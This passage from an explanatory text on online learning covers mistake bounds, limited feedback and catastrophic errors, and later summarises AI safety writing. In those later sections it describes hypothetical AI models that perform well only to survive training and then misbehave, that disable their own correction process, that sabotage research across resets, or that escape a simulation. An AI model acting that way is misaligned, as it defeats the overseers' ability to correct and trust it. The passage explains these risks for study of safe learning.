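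The learner can handle wrong records by running many copies of the advisor, each with a different assumption about which recorded outcomes are wrong. When a copy disagrees with a recorded outcome, it can either accept the outcome and learn from it, or assume the record is wrong and ignore it. One copy makes the right assumption every time, so it learns only from correct outcomes. The learner takes a weighted vote among the copies and reduces a copy's weight for each mistake or supposed recording error. If the original advisor makes at most k mistakes on correct records, and r of the records are wrong, the learner makes at most about 4.4(r + k) mistakes, counted against the recorded outcomes. This bound holds even if the learner doesn't know r or k.

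A learner that knows r and k can tune the weights to lower the bound. Filmus and colleagues have since bounded the mistakes of the best possible rules for a pool of fixed hypotheses. If the pool has Littlestone dimension d and its best hypothesis disagrees with k of the recorded outcomes, the best deterministic rule makes 2k mistakes, plus a term of order d and another of at most order √(kd). The best randomized rule makes k mistakes in expectation, plus terms of order d and √(kd). Both results hold even for infinite pools, as long as d is finite.

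## When outcomes are hidden or inputs react to the rule

All the bounds so far assume that the learner sees the outcome of every round. The halving algorithm uses the outcome in step 4 to remove the advisors that were wrong. If the learner makes a mistake but doesn't see the outcome, it removes nobody and can make the same mistake again. Suppose two of the three remaining advisors always answer no, and the third, which is perfect, always answers yes. Without outcomes, the learner follows the majority and is wrong in every round.

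### Checking a random sample of rounds

Suppose someone checks each round with probability p, regardless of what the advisors and the learner answered, and tells the learner the outcome. The learner updates its list only after checked rounds.

By the halving proof, the checks catch at most log2 N mistakes. Every mistake has the same chance p of being caught, so if the learner makes M mistakes in total, the expected number caught is p·E[M]. Therefore

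p·E[M] ≤ log2 N, which is the same as E[M] ≤ log2 N / p.

With 1,024 advisors and a 1% chance of a check, the mistake bound rises from ten to an expected 1,000. An opponent can force this average by splitting the survivors evenly and repeating the same split until a check catches the mistake. Against this opponent, the learner has about a 5% chance of making more than 1,570 mistakes.

In *Handling adversarial errors*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016) uses the same calculation to explain what "one" error means in a mistake bound. If the learner receives feedback on a random 1% of its decisions, each mistake counted in the bound corresponds to an average of 100 bad decisions, 99 of them without feedback. Ten mistakes correspond to an average of 1,000 bad decisions, which may include the most important decisions the learner makes. Christiano adds that if developers train a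 system for a month and then release it in a fixed form, there is no bound, because the system can repeat the same error for as long as people use it.

A higher checking rate p reduces the number of mistakes but requires more checks. If checks and mistakes count equally, their expected total over T rounds is at most pT + log2 N / p. This bound is lowest when p = √(log2 N / T), where it equals 2√(T log2 N). For 1,024 advisors and 100,000 rounds, the best rate is 1%, with about 1,000 checks and at most 1,000 expected mistakes. Over ten million rounds, the best rate is 0.1%, with about 10,000 checks and at most 10,000 expected mistakes.

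### Errors that random checks rarely reach

Christiano also describes an error that random checks almost never find. A learner has to say whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is even or odd. To test the answer without counting, an overseer asks the same question about 1 to 4,000 and about 4,001 to 8,000, and rewards the learner if the three answers are consistent. The overseer then picks one of the two halves at random and splits it in the same way. After about 13 steps, one number is left, and the overseer checks by hand whether it is prime.

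Suppose the learner's only error is to classify 1 as prime. Its answers are then wrong for every range that includes 1, but they are consistent with one another. The overseer discovers the error only if the random choices lead to the number 1, which happens about once in 8,000 attempts. Otherwise, the learner receives a good reward for a wrong answer. On average, it gives about 8,000 wrong answers before the overseer corrects it, although it has only one fact to learn.

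Christiano concludes that something has to direct the learner's attention to the cases most likely to surprise it. Disagreement within a pool of advisors can do this. Suppose two advisors in the pool differ only on whether 1 is prime. They disagree about the range from 1 to 8,000, and whenever they disagree about a range, they also disagree about exactly one of its halves. An overseer who always picks that half reaches the number 1 in about 13 steps. A learner with only one opinion to consult can't use this method.

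If the pool has a perfect advisor, a round needs no check when all the surviving advisors agree, because they must be right. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) applies this idea to choosing which rounds to check, with a method that makes checks more likely as disagreement increases.

A simple version for the halving algorithm shows why this works. If a fraction m of the survivors is in the minority, the learner checks the outcome with probability 1/log2(1/m). This is 100% for a tie, 50% when a quarter dissent, and 10% when there is one dissenter among 1,024. If the majority is wrong and the learner checks, only the minority survives, so log2 of the number of survivors falls by log2(1/m). Multiplying this fall by the probability of a check gives an expected fall of one per mistake. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most log2 N, the same bound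 as when the learner checks every round.

These savings depend on having a perfect advisor. If all the survivors can be wrong together, a learner that never checks unanimous answers won't detect the error, so it should check a small random sample of them too.

### When only one answer reveals the outcome

In many decisions, the learner's own answer determines whether it sees the outcome. A lender that refuses an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid. Researchers call this apple tasting, after a customer who must eat an apple to find out whether it is good. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2025) gives the example of a spam filter. Users can report spam that the filter delivers, but few look in the spam folder for legitimate emails.

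Suppose the learner sees the outcome only when it answers yes. If it wrongly answers yes, it strikes off every survivor that also answered yes. If it wrongly answers no, it doesn't discover the mistake, so it strikes off nobody. The learner could avoid hidden mistakes by answering yes whenever at least one survivor does. Each mistake would then remove at least one advisor, so the learner would make at most N−1 mistakes, which is a reasonable bound for ten advisors but a poor one for a million.

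No deterministic rule can restore the log2 N mistake bound in general. Suppose 10,000 rounds are divided into 100 blocks of 100. In each block a different advisor answers yes and all the others answer no, and one more advisor answers no in every round. If the learner answers yes at least once in every block, the opponent makes every outcome no, and the learner has made at least 100 mistakes. If the learner answers no throughout some block, the opponent can make that block's advisor the perfect one, so all 100 of the learner's answers in that block were mistakes.

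If the learner saw every outcome, it would make at most one mistake on this pool, as in the faulty-part pool. With one-sided feedback, it has to test each advisor or risk ignoring the perfect one for a whole block. A game four times as long can be divided into 200 blocks of 200 rounds, so the opponent can force 200 mistakes if the pool is large enough. The worst-case number of mistakes therefore grows with the length of the game, even though one advisor is perfect.

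Chase and Mehalel's rule balances the two kinds of mistake. Each survivor starts with a weight of 1, which is multiplied by 2^η whenever that survivor answers yes and the learner answers no. The learner answers yes if the survivors answering yes have a total weight of at least N. Whereas weighted majority lowers an advisor's weight when the advisor is wrong, this rule raises it when the learner overrules the advisor's yes, because the learner's no may have been a hidden mistake.

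We can bound the two kinds of mistake separately:

- **Wrong refusals.** Each one adds 1 to the perfect advisor's d. Once d reaches log2 N / η, that advisor's weight is N and it can decide the vote alone, so there are at most log2 N / η + 1 wrong refusals.
- **Wrong acceptances.** Each one removes a weight of at least N. The total weight starts at N and grows only when the learner refuses. The survivors it overrules then weigh less than N together, so each refusal adds at most ηN. Over T rounds, there can be at most 1 + ηT wrong acceptances.

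With η = √(log2 N / T), the total is at most 2√(T log2 N) + 2 if T > log2 N. For a million advisors and 100,000 rounds, the bound is about 2,800 mistakes, compared with 19 when the learner sees every outcome. The published proof uses a different argument and has larger constants.

If the best advisor makes k mistakes, the best ceiling for a deterministic learner is

Θ(√(T(k + log N))),

provided that k ≤ T ≤ N < 2^(T/2) and T ≥ 2. The condition T ≤ N matters in practice. The rule's guarantee also holds for smaller pools, but it may no longer be the best available. If N is at most √T, the best ceiling in a pool with a perfect advisor is of order N and doesn't grow with time. A learner with 1,024 advisors and ten million rounds does better to answer yes whenever any survivor does, since it then makes at most 1,023 mistakes.

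When the best advisor makes mistakes, a deterministic learner can be forced to make many more, because one bad result no longer rules an advisor out. If the best advisor can make k = 100 mistakes in 10,000 rounds, the opponent can use ten blocks of 1,000 rounds. The learner either tests each block's advisor at least 100 times or risks being wrong for the whole block, so it makes at least 1,000 mistakes. Chase and Mehalel report that a randomized learner can keep its expected mistakes to k plus a term of order √(T log N), because the opponent can't predict when the learner will test an advisor.

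For infinite hypothesis classes, *Apple Tasting* (2023) requires only that the number of mistakes grow more slowly than the number of rounds. Chase and Mehalel show that a deterministic learner can achieve this for every class with a finite mistake bound under full feedback.

Letting the learner choose the order of the questions doesn't always help. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) studies a learner that receives all n questions at the start and answers them in any order. It finds that in the realizable setting, depending on the class of hypotheses, the number of mistakes stays constant, grows without limit but no faster than log n, grows roughly as √n, or grows in proportion to n. For a machine with infinitely many parts, at most one of them faulty, it grows roughly as √n. If the list includes √n questions about each of √n parts, the learner still has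 to test every part once or risk getting all the questions about one part wrong.

The user can stop this growth by checking a random sample of refusals. If someone reviews a random 1% of the spam folder, every mistake has at least a 1% chance of being noticed. The ceiling is then log2 N / p again, however long the game lasts.

### Learning only whether an answer was right

When there are many possible answers, the learner may find out that its answer was wrong without learning the correct one, as when a viewer doesn't click on an ad. This is called bandit feedback.

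In *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification*, Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2024) prove that when there are r possible answers and one advisor is perfect, a learner that follows the most popular answer makes at most r·ln(N/r) + r − 1 mistakes. Their main result is that, for every class of hypotheses, bandit feedback multiplies a randomized learner's mistakes by a factor of at most order r. Earlier work had shown that the factor can be of order r·log r for deterministic learners, but the randomized case was open.

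These are the guarantees for 1,024 advisors, one of them perfect:

| Possible answers | Deterministic, correct answer shown | Deterministic, right or wrong only | Random, correct answer shown | Random, right or wrong only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 5 | 21 |
| 100 | 10 | 331 | 5 | 124 |

Randomness helps more here than with full feedback, where it can at most halve the number of mistakes. An opponent that knows the learner's answer can always declare it wrong. If the surviving advisors are evenly divided among r answers, a learner that picks one at random has a 1/r chance of being right, and a right answer eliminates every advisor who gave a different one.

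If the best advisor conflicts with the feedback k times, the best possible mistake bound is of order r(log(N/r) + k + 1) for a deterministic learner. For a randomized learner facing an opponent that adapts to its answers, the bound is of order r(log N / log r + k). In both cases, each conflict can cause the learner to make a number of additional mistakes proportional to r.

### Inputs that respond to the rule

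The halving algorithm can also fail when the learner sees every outcome, if people change their inputs in response to its rule. In *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024) use the example of loan applicants who open extra credit cards to raise their credit scores. In their model, the learner announces its rule first, and each applicant then makes one small change if that is enough to get approved.

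In the central example, ten advisors each approve a different kind of applicant. For instance, advisor 1 might approve only people with certificate 1, advisor 2 only people with certificate 2, and so on. An applicant without a certificate can obtain any one of the ten, and an applicant who has one can hide it.

At most one advisor in ten supports any given kind of applicant, so a learner that follows the majority refuses everyone. Someone who would repay the loan but has no certificate then has no reason to get a certificate, applies without one, and is refused. The learner has made a mistake, but no advisor has, because under any single advisor's rule the applicant would have obtained the right certificate and received the loan. The learner therefore removes no advisors, and if similar applicants keep coming, it makes a mistake in every round.

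Ahmadi and colleagues show that an obvious fix also fails. The learner could take a majority vote on who would end up with a loan under each advisor's rule. Under all ten rules, a person who starts without a certificate ends up with a loan, so the learner approves applicants who have none. Someone with certificate 4 who won't repay can then hide it and get the loan. Only advisor 4 would have made this mistake, but the learner sees an applicant without a certificate and can't tell which advisor to remove.

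Their solution is to approve applicants with much less than a majority. Let Δ be the largest number of alternatives that any applicant can switch to, which is ten in the example. The learner approves an applicant if at least 1/(Δ+2) of the survivors would. When it makes a mistake, it updates its list as follows:

- If it approved someone it should have refused, it strikes off every survivor that approves the applicant as presented. These are at least 1/(Δ+2) of the list.
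- If it refused someone it should have approved, that person had no way to get approved. Each of the at most Δ+1 options, including making no change, had the support of less than 1/(Δ+2) of the survivors. At least 1/(Δ+2) of them therefore support none of the options, and the learner strikes those off.

The perfect advisor always stays in the pool, so the learner makes at most (Δ+2)·ln N mistakes. For 1,024 advisors and Δ = 10, that is at most 83 mistakes. In the certificate example, the learner approves all ten certificates, because one advisor in ten is above the threshold of one in twelve. Applicants who would repay can get a certificate, and each wrongly approved applicant exposes one bad advisor, so the learner makes at most nine mistakes. No deterministic rule can guarantee fewer than Δ−1 = 9 mistakes on this pool.

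The learner has to know which changes applicants can make. It can also allow for changes that are impossible, but this may increase Δ. If the best advisor makes k mistakes, a weighted version of the rule makes at most e(Δ+2)(ln N + k) mistakes, and no deterministic rule can guarantee fewer than Δ·k.

A randomized learner can avoid multiplying k by Δ if it draws its rule first and shows that rule to applicants before they respond. In a few random rounds, it approves everyone, so applicants have no reason to change anything. The learner then sees them as they are and can work out how every advisor would have done. If applicants know only the probabilities when they respond, the factor of order Δ remains.

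### What to verify before quoting log2 N

The log2 N bound requires outcomes that come from a source independent of the learner. If a hospital acts on its panel's majority diagnosis and then records that diagnosis as correct, the majority will always appear to be right, and the halving algorithm will remove the perfect advisor the first time that advisor disagrees with the majority.

The number of mistakes depends on how often outcomes arrive for the questions on which the survivors disagree, so an average over all questions can be misleading. If checks cover 1% of all cases but only 0.01% of cases of a rare disease, the expected number of mistakes on that disease could reach 100,000 with 1,024 advisors. Hedge has a similar problem if it updates only in rounds when it requests the outcome.

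The user should also count the outcomes separately for each answer the learner gave. If nearly all of them follow approvals, the learner is in the apple-tasting setting, and even many outcomes may give no information about its refusals. Feedback from complaints can have the opposite bias, since people who wrongly received a loan seldom complain.

The user can check whether the inputs depend on the rule by comparing the cases that arrive before and after the rule changes. If many applicants suddenly have the features that the new rule rewards, they are probably responding to it. In that case, old records don't show how each advisor would have performed if the learner had followed that advisor, because the applicants in those records were responding to a different rule.

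## What a mistake bound promises when one error cannot be undone

Even when all the conditions for the halving bound hold, a learner with 1,024 advisors can make ten mistakes, any one of which could do irreversible harm.

Someone who relies on a mistake bound may want few mistakes, little total harm, or no mistake that does irreversible harm. On its own, the log2 N bound guarantees only that the mistakes are few.

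### From a count to a cost

If each mistake costs at most a known amount c, the halving algorithm's mistakes cost at most c·log2 N in total. If the stakes vary, the total is at most the sum of the log2 N highest stakes. Suppose a million rounds have $100 at stake and one has $10 million. Ten mistakes could then cost $10,000,900, almost all of it from one round.

Regret bounds also require a limit on the loss in any one round. Hedge requires losses between 0 and 1, so the user has to divide each loss by the worst possible loss. With 16 advisors and 10,000 rounds, the regret is at most 118 times the worst possible loss. If that loss is as bad as 10,000 ordinary mistakes, the bound is equivalent to more than a million ordinary mistakes, although a learner that made an ordinary mistake in every round would make only 10,000.

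*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that most algorithms with regret guarantees assume every mistake is recoverable, and essentially work by trying every possible behaviour. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies rewards that have no lower limit. Plaut objects to optimistic exploration, in which a learner tries uncertain options because they may turn out well, because this approach assumes later gains can make up for early mistakes.

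To rule out catastrophe when any mistake could be one, the learner needs a mistake bound of zero. For the halving bound, this means that log2 N must be below 1, so the pool has a single advisor and the learner has nothing to learn. (A larger pool also works if more than half of its advisors are perfect.)

### The chance of making no mistakes

A learner with several advisors might still finish the game without a mistake. The derivation below shows how unlikely this can be. It uses the even-split sequence, but a fair coin rather than an opponent decides each outcome.

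However the coin lands, one of the eight advisors matches all three outcomes. But nothing the learner has seen helps it predict the next flip, so each of its answers has a 50% chance of being right. The chance that all three are right is ½ × ½ × ½, or 1 in 8.

When N is a power of two, the sequence lasts log2 N rounds, and the chance of making no mistakes is

(1/2)^(log2 N) = 1/N.

For 64 advisors, it is 1 in 64. This holds for every rule that must answer in every round, including random ones. The average number of mistakes, which Filmus and colleagues study, gives a much milder impression:

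| Advisors | Most mistakes by the halving algorithm | Average mistakes by any rule when a coin decides | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | certain |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 in 2 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 in 8 |
| 64 | 6 | 3 | 1 in 64 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 5 | 1 in 1,024 |

Doubling the pool adds only one mistake to the bound, but it halves the chance of making none.

A pool with a lower mistake bound may be no safer. In the faulty-part pool, a learner that answers no until it errs makes at most one mistake. Suppose the faulty part is equally likely to be any of the 1,024, and the questions go through the first 1,023 parts in turn. The learner avoids a mistake only if the last part is the faulty one, a 1 in 1,024 chance. If it instead answered yes for an earlier part, it would avoid a mistake only if that part were the faulty one, which is just as unlikely.

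The two pools give the same result for a general reason. If the questions and the advice are fixed in advance, a deterministic rule can be right in every round on only one sequence of outcomes. Until it makes a mistake, the past outcomes match its own answers, so its next answer is already determined. If each advisor is equally likely to be perfect and no two of them agree in every round, that sequence has a probability of at most 1/N. A randomized rule chooses at random among deterministic rules, so its chance of making no mistakes is also at most 1/N.

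With N advisors, a learner can guarantee a 1/N chance of making no mistakes by picking one advisor at random before the first round and following it to the end, whatever the outcomes, provided that the opponent doesn't know which advisor was picked. The halving algorithm can't guarantee any chance of this if at least two advisors can disagree, because an opponent that knows the algorithm can then always force a mistake.

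If the learner has reason to trust one advisor more than the others, it should follow that one. Following an advisor that is 90% likely to be perfect gives the learner at least a 90% chance of making no mistakes. If each of the other advisors disagrees with that one at some point, no strategy that always gives an answer can guarantee a higher chance.

These are worst cases, and a majority vote can do much better when advisors err independently. If five advisors each err in 0.1% of rounds, their majority is wrong in about one round in 100 million. The even-split sequence removes this advantage by making half of the survivors wrong in every round.

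### When only some mistakes are catastrophic

Most mistakes do limited harm even in dangerous work. Suppose that each mistake has a probability q of being catastrophic, independently of the others. A learner that makes M mistakes then avoids catastrophe with probability (1−q)^M, so the halving algorithm's chance of survival is at least

(1−q)^(log2 N).

For 1,024 advisors, this is about 0.35 if q is 0.1 and 0.99 if q is 0.001. No deterministic rule can guarantee more when the advisors may answer in any combination, because an opponent can force all ten mistakes.

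Randomness improves the guarantee if the opponent doesn't know the draws. With 1,024 advisors, the vote-based rule makes at most five mistakes on average. Its chance of survival is at least (1−q)^5, because the average of (1−q)^M, where M is the number of mistakes, is never below (1−q) raised to the average of M. When a coin decides the outcomes, each round ends in catastrophe with probability q/2, whatever the learner does, so no rule can guarantee a survival probability above (1−q/2)^10.

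| Chance that a mistake is catastrophic (q) | Survival guaranteed by the halving algorithm | Survival guaranteed by the vote-based rule | Most that any rule can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 3.1% | 5.6% |
| 0.1 | 35% | 59% | 60% |
| 0.01 | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| 0.001 | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% |

When q is small, the halving algorithm's risk is about q·log2 N. To keep the total risk below 1% with 1,024 advisors, q has to be about 0.001 or less.

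The chance of survival falls quickly as mistakes accumulate. If the learner gets feedback on only 1% of rounds, the expected number of mistakes can reach 1,000, and the guaranteed chance of survival for q = 0.001 falls from 99% to 37%. If the best advisor errs in 1% of a million rounds, it makes 10,000 mistakes, and a learner that matched it exactly would survive with probability of about 1 in 22,000.

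Some researchers try to control the chance of disaster instead of the number of mistakes. Plaut and colleagues treat each round's payoff as the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and try to keep the product of these probabilities high. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) bounds how likely a dangerous event can become when a learner imitates a demonstrator it can query.

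### Mistakes at the worst moment

The survival formula assumes that mistakes are no more likely in dangerous rounds than in harmless ones. The mistake bound does not guarantee this, because it limits only the total number of mistakes.

Suppose 1,023 colluding advisors share a pool with one perfect advisor. For 10,000 rounds all 1,024 answer correctly, so the halving algorithm removes nobody. In the next round, which matters more than all the others together, the colluders give the same wrong answer. The learner follows them, then removes all 1,023. It has made one mistake in 10,001 rounds, well within its bound of ten.

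If there are several important rounds, the colluders can take turns giving wrong advice, as in the even-split sequence. If ties go against the learner, the colluders can make it err in ten rounds of their choice.

The learner can't identify colluding advisors before their first wrong answer, because until then their records are identical to the perfect advisor's. By the rule of three, 10,000 correct answers suggest an error rate of at most 0.03%, but only if future rounds resemble past ones. Randomizing the prediction hardly helps, because the vote-based rule would still follow the colluders with a probability of more than 99.9%. A learner that could decline to answer when advisors with no past mistakes disagree could avoid the error, because the perfect advisor would disagree with the colluders.

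The same thing can happen without collusion. Emergencies are rare, so a weakness that all but one of the advisors share may go unnoticed until the first emergency. In *Handling adversarial errors*, Christiano observes that a learner may take a long time to learn parts of a domain that seldom come up, but that its ignorance does no damage in the meantime. The danger begins when the learner has to act on one of these rare cases before it has learned anything about that kind of case.

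### Why errors might be timed against us

Christiano argues that developers should build systems that can withstand a small number of errors at the worst possible times, which seems to him by far the least demanding option. Developers could instead abandon supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, but he thinks it works too well in practice to give up. They could also try to understand it well enough to predict when errors will happen, but he doubts that this is possible.

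His argument applies even if no one is plotting against the system. If a design fails when errors come at bad times, its developers can prove it safe only by making a further assumption about when errors come, and he knows of no good candidates. Such a failure may also show that the training data leaves out the cases that matter, as in his example about prime numbers.

He also gives two reasons why errors might come at the worst moment, though he calls both scenarios somewhat outlandish. One reason is selection. If aliens bred humans to solve puzzles, allowing them one child for each solution, the humans would become good at puzzles but would also care about many other things. If they found out that their answers had effects outside their artificial world, they might give a wrong answer on purpose to escape. Training similarly selects models by their performance, so it could produce a model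 that performs well only to survive, and that behaves differently once its survival no longer depends on its performance.

The other reason involves a learner that weighs many hypotheses about the world. Some of them almost always make the same predictions as the true one, so the evidence rarely counts against them. One example is the hypothesis that the world is a computer simulation. A learner that gives it a high probability, and expects the simulation to end in a few minutes, may do something strange before then.

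In both cases, Christiano replies that the number of strange episodes is limited. When the simulation fails to end, the learner lowers the probability of that hypothesis, and the bound for advisors with unequal votes limits how often this can happen. Likewise, if selection continues and a model that simply does its job is available, selection will favor it over one that misbehaves at a critical moment. If people can survive a few bad episodes, they can wait for them to stop.

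He acknowledges that this can fail, for example if the selection process gets stuck and never finds the honest model. The reply also depends on being able to correct the system after each episode. If a model uses its first opportunity to disable the selection process, that process can no longer penalize it.

### Where each mistake can be survived

A mistake bound can rule out a catastrophe that takes several mistakes to cause. Let Z be the smallest number of mistakes that can cause one. With N advisors, the halving algorithm always makes fewer than Z mistakes if log2 N < Z, or equivalently N < 2^Z. When a single mistake is enough, Z is 1 and only a pool of one advisor is safe. If a catastrophe takes at least 11 mistakes, the learner can safely use up to 2,047 advisors.

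*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a datacentre with no outside connection, and sends back a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre. During training, two copies of the agent debate whether an answer is correct, and a judge rewards the winner. The company continues this training while the agent works, to keep the agent's error rate low.

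Some errors will remain, and the developers can't tell which ones. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that each error is as harmful as a skilled saboteur could make it. A developer using their argument would have to show that effective sabotage takes at least Z bad actions, and that the agent is too accurate to take that many before the next reset. The argument depends on the resets, because otherwise bad actions could accumulate from one run to the next. The agent might interfere with the resets, or separate runs might coordinate because they come from the same system.

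They call their argument "not that strong with current techniques" and expect that its assumption about many small errors will probably fail for the most dangerous superhuman systems. They see some hope in the possibility that human judges may make fewer errors when the consequences are more severe, in which case the remaining errors would be minor. Colluding advisors would aim for the opposite pattern.

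Their assumption about the setting comes from *Low-Stakes Alignment* (Christiano, 2021). A setting is low-stakes if any small number of decisions matters very little, so that developers can retrain the system before anything irreversible happens. Let ρ be the most value that one decision can lose, k the number of decisions the system makes before retraining takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to stay within

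O(ρk√T)

of the value that a well-behaved system would achieve, where O means up to a constant factor. The product ρk is the damage the system can do before anyone corrects it. If it is close to everything of value, the goal is meaningless.

As retraining slows, k grows, so an error that is harmless in a system developers correct every hour may be disastrous in one they correct every year. The √T form is also proven only for certain simple learning problems, though Christiano expects, on heuristic grounds, that neural networks behave similarly.

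A process can be unsafe even when each decision in it has low stakes. Christiano imagines a society whose safeguards make any big change slow. An AI system can still do great harm there through thousands of small steps that humans don't understand. If nobody recognises a step as a mistake, the learner gets no feedback from it, and the bound doesn't apply.

### Making the mistakes in imagination

When even one mistake is unacceptable, a learner could try to make all of its mistakes before it acts. *Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano 2019, first published in 2016) describes how this might work. Christiano defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car speeding up in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian.

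In his model, an agent goes through a series of episodes. Each one produces a transcript of what the agent observed and did, and a reward between 0 and 1. During training, the agent can ask an oracle whether any transcript is catastrophic. The transcript can be imagined, so training can start before the agent acts in the world. While acting, the agent has no time to consult the oracle, and a single real catastrophe means failure.

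The two measures of an agent's performance are therefore its probability of catastrophe and its total reward if no catastrophe happens. The agent only has to match the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision, even if another policy earns more reward.

Before each real episode, the agent goes through a hardening loop:

1. Run the agent in every possible imagined environment and show the transcripts to the oracle.
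2. If a transcript is catastrophic, add it to the training data with a reward of −1, retrain the agent, and return to step 1.

The loop ends when no environment leads the agent to a catastrophe. Christiano notes that the number of times step 2 repeats is bounded by the time the agent needs to learn the best catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of episodes.

We can apply the loop to the halving algorithm. Suppose that one of 1,024 advisors never gives a catastrophic answer. The learner repeatedly searches for an imagined question on which the majority's answer would be catastrophic, and removes every advisor who gave that answer. Each removal at least halves the list, so the learner can find at most ten such questions. After that, the majority will not give a catastrophic answer to any possible question. The mistake bound still allows ten mistakes, but all the catastrophic ones occur on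 imagined questions.

The search is difficult because the number of possible environments grows exponentially with their length. If an environment gives one of two observations at each of 50 steps, there are about 10^15 possible sequences. Checking a million sequences per second would take about 36 years, and the agent has to repeat the search before every episode.

Christiano suggests replacing the full search with a second AI system, an adversary that plays the environment and wins if it leads the agent into a catastrophe. The agent and adversary play a set number of games before each real episode. If the adversary wins one, both systems learn from it and the count starts again. The real episode begins once the adversary has lost that many games in a row. The hope is that the real environment won't cause a catastrophe that the adversary missed, but the adversary's losses don't prove this.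 Christiano doesn't think the method can work on its own.

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) later tried adversarial training on a text-generation task, as a test case for settings where a single failure could be catastrophic. They built a tool to help people find inputs that make the system fail.

The oracle can also fail, because a powerful system might take a catastrophic action that looks harmless to a human judge. Christiano therefore wants the judge to be a team of humans and AI systems that is more competent than the agent being trained.

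### Can any policy be safe in every environment?

The hardening loop assumes that some policy never produces a catastrophic transcript in any environment. In a comment on the essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objects that this is a strong assumption. If the oracle judges only by what happens, and the environment can do anything, some environment will produce a disaster whatever the agent does, so no policy is safe and the loop never ends.

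The same problem arises in medicine, where some patients die whatever their doctors do. If every death counts as a catastrophic mistake, the algorithm will soon eliminate even a perfect advisor.

Another commenter, rmoehn, replies that the essay's oracle also sees the agent's actions, and should call a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision given observations we could expect it to handle. Shah answers that this goal is more modest than preventing every catastrophe, since the agent avoids only those it could have foreseen. He thinks the essay should have stated this requirement for the oracle, and rmoehn agrees. rmoehn adds that an agent responsible for every disaster would spend much of its effort preventing disasters instead of doing its task.

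Shah also asked whether agents need this training, since a corrigible agent, one that accepts human correction, might know enough to avoid catastrophes without it. The researcher Wei Dai replied that without training for the worst case, an agent might only look corrigible in training and do harm after its release. Shah accepted this point.

### Bandit models with catastrophes

The exponential search might be unnecessary if the learner had some idea of where to look. *Online Learning 2*, a post that describes an idea by the researcher Jessica Taylor, develops this for a learner that chooses one advisor at a time and sees only that advisor's result (bandit feedback). During an exploration phase, the learner can try dangerous advisors without harm, because it works in a simulation or human overseers review the advice. It then has to choose one advisor and follow it in the real world.

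The learner scores each advisor by its average reward minus 1/τ times its average risk of catastrophe, where τ is a very small number that sets the tolerable level of risk. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and one advisor has no risk, the best score is at least zero. Any advisor whose score is within ε of the best then has a risk of at most (1+ε)τ per round. With τ at one in a billion and a small ε, the total risk over a million rounds is at most about 0.1%.

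If an advisor fails catastrophically on one input in a million, the learner needs about a million ordinary examples on average to see one failure, which takes too long. Taylor proposes drawing examples from a guess about which inputs are dangerous. The guess can be poor, as long as it has a "grain of truth", meaning it gives the dangerous inputs at least a fixed fraction 1/a of their proper weight. If a is 100, the learner needs at most about 100 examples on average to reach a dangerous input.

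The learner also caps the penalty for risk, so that a single terrible result can't dominate an advisor's score. *Online Learning 2* proves that an advisor with a nearly optimal score under the cap is also nearly optimal without it. The number of examples the learner needs then grows with a² and no longer depends on how small τ is. A reply under the post calls the square "almost certainly unnecessary".

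In a second model based on Taylor's idea, the learner chooses an advisor in every round and then decides at random whether to have its advice reviewed or to act on it. There is no separate exploration phase, and an opponent chooses the inputs. Over T rounds, the number of reviews and the regret both grow roughly as T^(5/6), whatever τ is. For a million rounds, T^(5/6) is 100,000. The learner needs an estimate of how often to review each advisor. No estimate can be too low, but their total can be too high by a constant factor.

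Both models require an advisor with no risk of catastrophe, just as the halving algorithm requires a perfect one. They also require advance knowledge of where the danger is, and *Online Learning 2* acknowledges that a guess with a grain of truth for every advisor may be very difficult to find. Exploration can also cause real catastrophes if an AI system can escape from the simulation in which it makes its practice mistakes.

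## Acting only when the surviving advisors agree

A learner that must answer every question may have only a 1/N chance of making no mistakes. It can do much better if it may sometimes decline to answer and ask a mentor, meaning a trusted source outside the pool that knows the right answer. jessicat (2016), in *Reliable prediction*, argues that where a single wrong prediction can cause a catastrophe, a system should either predict reliably or indicate that its prediction might be unreliable. Disagreement among the surviving advisors can serve as that warning:

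1. Collect the answers of the surviving advisors.
2. If they all agree, give that answer.
3. If they disagree, ask the mentor, act on the mentor's answer, and strike off every advisor that gave a different one.

If the pool of N advisors includes a perfect one and the mentor is always right, the learner makes no mistakes. The perfect advisor is never removed, so any answer the survivors all give must be right. The learner also asks the mentor at most N−1 times, because it asks only when the survivors disagree, and each of the mentor's answers then removes at least one imperfect advisor.

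On the two eight-advisor sequences, the rule compares with the halving algorithm as follows:

| Sequence | Halving: mistakes | Unanimity: asks | Unanimity: mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Single dissenter | 0 or 1 | 7 | 0 |

In the even-split sequence, the learner asks three times and eliminates four advisors, then two, then one. In the single-dissenter sequence, it eliminates only one advisor each time it asks. The halving algorithm follows the majority when a single advisor dissents, but a learner that requires unanimity has to ask every time.

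The rule also protects the learner from the 1,023 colluding advisors that wait 10,000 rounds before giving bad advice, since the learner can remove them all after asking once. Copies of a bad advisor don't make the learner ask more often, because it removes them all together. If a pool of 1,024 contains only ten different advisors, the learner asks at most nine times.

### Knowing what it knows

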